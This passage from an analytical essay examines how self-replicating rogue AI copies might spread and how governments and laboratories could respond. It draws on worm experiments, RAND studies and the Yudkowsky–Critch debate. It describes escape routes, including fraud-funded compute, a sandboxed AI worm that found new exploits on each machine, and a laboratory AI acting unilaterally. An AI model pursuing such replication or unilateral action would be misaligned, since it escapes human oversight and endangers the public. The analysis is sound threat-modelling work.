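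The need for money slows the growth but may not stop it. Running a thousand copies on rented hardware would cost about $57 million a year. The FBI recorded $2.9 billion in losses from fraudulent business emails in 2023, so the copies would have to take about 2% of that total to cover their costs. A million copies would need $57 billion a year, roughly twenty times the total.

### Why a worm's doubling time does not transfer

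The larger Qwen model is about 300 million times as big as Slammer, but the shortage of suitable machines matters more. If Slammer had needed a server with a powerful GPU, and only one in 1,000 of its 75,000 victims had been such a server, the formula for random scanning implies that its doubling time would have risen from 8.5 seconds to almost two and a half hours and that it would have stopped at 75 copies.

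A self-copying model could get around the shortage by putting its weights on only some of the machines it spreads to. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built such a worm and released it in an isolated network of 33 machines. Computers with a GPU ran a downloadable model, and copies of the worm on weaker devices sent their queries to those computers. In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network.

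Growing from one machine to about 20 takes 4.4 doublings, so the worm doubled roughly every day and a half. The researchers had given the machines common weaknesses, but they left out features that would have helped the worm hide. Patching a single flaw, which stopped older worms, would not have stopped this one, because its model looked for a new way into each machine. The model even used three flaws that became public after its training ended.

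Zhou and Freeman (2026), two Anthropic researchers, argue in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months from spreading across household devices such as cheap television boxes. They got a small model to run on eight of nine kinds of hardware. They expect the number of infected devices to double within days. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become about 1,000 in a month and a million in two.

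Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the tests left out some security steps. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics also object that the experiments do not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere. These objections describe the experiments fairly, but Zhou and Freeman were forecasting what future models could do. They acknowledge that small models still make mistakes when combining the steps, but expect these models to reach the necessary level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the past rate.

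At least for now, there seems to be a trade-off: the most capable models need scarce chips, while models that run on abundant devices are weaker and spread slowly. Better small models would reduce this trade-off.

### What a government could order

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines what the United States could do if an AI had already spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. It considers three measures that one country might take alone, at short notice and with global effect.

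The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. There would be pauses of unknown length between explosions.

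Missiles could arrive within an hour, but a president would need answers to several questions before ordering them:

- Would the pulse destroy the right computers? A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and Vermeer thinks that nobody can know the real effect without trying it.
- Are there enough suitable warheads and missiles?
- Would the attack hurt the AI more than the people fighting it? They need electricity and computers too.
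- Would other nuclear powers believe the explanation? Without convincing communication beforehand, the launch would look like a first strike, and they might retaliate.

The president could not get an answer to the first question in either ten hours or 70 days. The last question requires talks with Russia and China, and governments would have to prepare those talks long before such a crisis.

Shutting down the internet would do less permanent damage. Governments could interfere with the systems that route traffic or translate website names into addresses, or physically disconnect cables and equipment. Before ordering this, a government would need to know which connections to cut and have operators, many of them abroad, ready to cut them. A 1934 American law lets the president close communications facilities in a war or under threat of one, but it is unclear how far the law covers the internet,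 and it gives no power over foreign networks. Vermeer expects a shutdown would severely disrupt essential services and still be incomplete. It could slow the AI's spread, but copies already on a computer would keep running.

The third option is to use a specialised AI against the rogue one. A "hunter/killer" program would find and destroy copies of the rogue AI, while "digital vermin" would spread through networks and compete with those copies for computing power. Somebody would have to build and test either kind beforehand and make sure that people could stop it. It would also have to enter other people's computers in many countries, which raises the same questions of permission that delayed Operation Glowing Symphony. Vermeer calls this option speculative and warns that people might lose control of the new program as well.

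Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together before a crisis and focus on preventing one. The study deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre. These would probably be far more useful early on, when a few dozen copies run on identifiable machines.

### A week to find out who did it

Another RAND team tested how officials might decide. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the same two-hour exercise with four groups, which included current and former government officials. Players acted as the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around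 the world.

The players' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to mobilise against it, perhaps around Taiwan, but if an AI had done it, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so a wrong guess in the first week might have made the right response impossible. They identified some measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres the attackers might have entered and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

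The game's designers chose the one-week figure, so it does not measure how long a real investigation would take. In a week, copies that rented their computers would have doubled once, while copies that doubled every hour would have passed 1,000 on the first day and probably filled every server they could use.

Players said that the United States had no detailed plan for such an attack and lacked the means to carry one out. They doubted that the government could shut down selected machines quickly, because private companies own most of them and foreign companies made many. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), by Generous, Cook and Pruet of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, describes a similar gap in military doctrine. Defence planners prepare for human opponents, whom they can threaten, but a rogue AI might be impossible to deter.

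### Yudkowsky and Critch on who should act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, doubts that institutions will act in time. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he argued that the first developers of a very powerful AI have to use it for a "pivotal act", one large intervention that stops everybody else from building a dangerous one. To illustrate the scale required, he gave the example of an AI that destroys all the GPUs in the world, though he did not propose this as a plan. He thought the developers couldn't just hold back, because he expected about five more groups to catch up within two years and have the same destructive ability.

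Andrew Critch had objected to this kind of plan earlier the same year. He warned that it could frighten rivals and attract reckless staff, and he disputed the assumption that the outside world could not be persuaded. He argued that a laboratory with such a powerful AI would also have extraordinary evidence of the danger. It could show this evidence to governments and other institutions with the power to act, and help them respond.

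If the copies double every hour, Critch's proposal is too slow. One copy would become more than 1,000 in ten hours, and no court or council could examine the evidence in that time. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies just to detect an intrusion.

But a pivotal act would not necessarily be fast enough either. The defending AI would have to exist already, recognise the copies and have a way into the machines they run on. Its developers would also have to trust it with that power before the attack. If they have time to prepare all this, they can also ask a government for standing permission, like the permission a captain gives when he puts the Phalanx gun into automatic mode. The ten-hour clock is therefore a good argument for deciding beforehand, but it does not show that a laboratory should decide alone.

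The slower cases support Critch's view. Suppose the copies rent their computers and double every seven days. If somebody detects them after ten days and the authorities then need 38 days to act, as the FBI did with the web shells, there will be about 116 copies by then, well below 1,000. The companies that rent out the computers could act sooner by closing the copies' accounts.

Responders can shrink the population without finding every copy at once, as long as they remove copies faster, on average, than the copies reproduce. If each copy makes another every seven days, responders have about a week to find each one. If it makes another every hour, they have about an hour. Slowing reproduction therefore helps as much as removing copies faster. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) criticises courts for answering questions about AI agents slowly and after the fact, and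 proposes that organisations deal only with agents on a legal register. Such a rule could make it harder for an unregistered copy to earn money or rent a server, but it would not affect copies on stolen machines.

Yudkowsky could answer that a single overlooked copy can restart the growth, and that institutions often fail to act on good evidence, as the WHO did with Ebola in 2014 and the Security Council did with Ukraine.

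His own argument, however, mostly concerns the two years in which rival developers catch up, not the hours in which a model might copy itself. A government can act within two years, though some procedures take longer, and the change to Rule 41 took three. The American order of 12 June against Anthropic's models shows that a government can move quickly against a developer it can identify, but an international limit would also require governments that distrust one another to agree. Yudkowsky himself later called for a worldwide halt to large training runs, writing in *Time* magazine in 2023 that states should be willing to enforce it with air strikes on data centres.

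The RAND studies give Critch's side more support on the danger of acting alone. Other countries might see a sudden attack on their computers as an act of war, whether a government or a laboratory's AI carried it out. In the exercise, the players needed evidence about the attacker before they could choose between confronting China and working with it. If an AI had destroyed the rogue copies without explaining itself, the players might have had to guess who had attacked whom.
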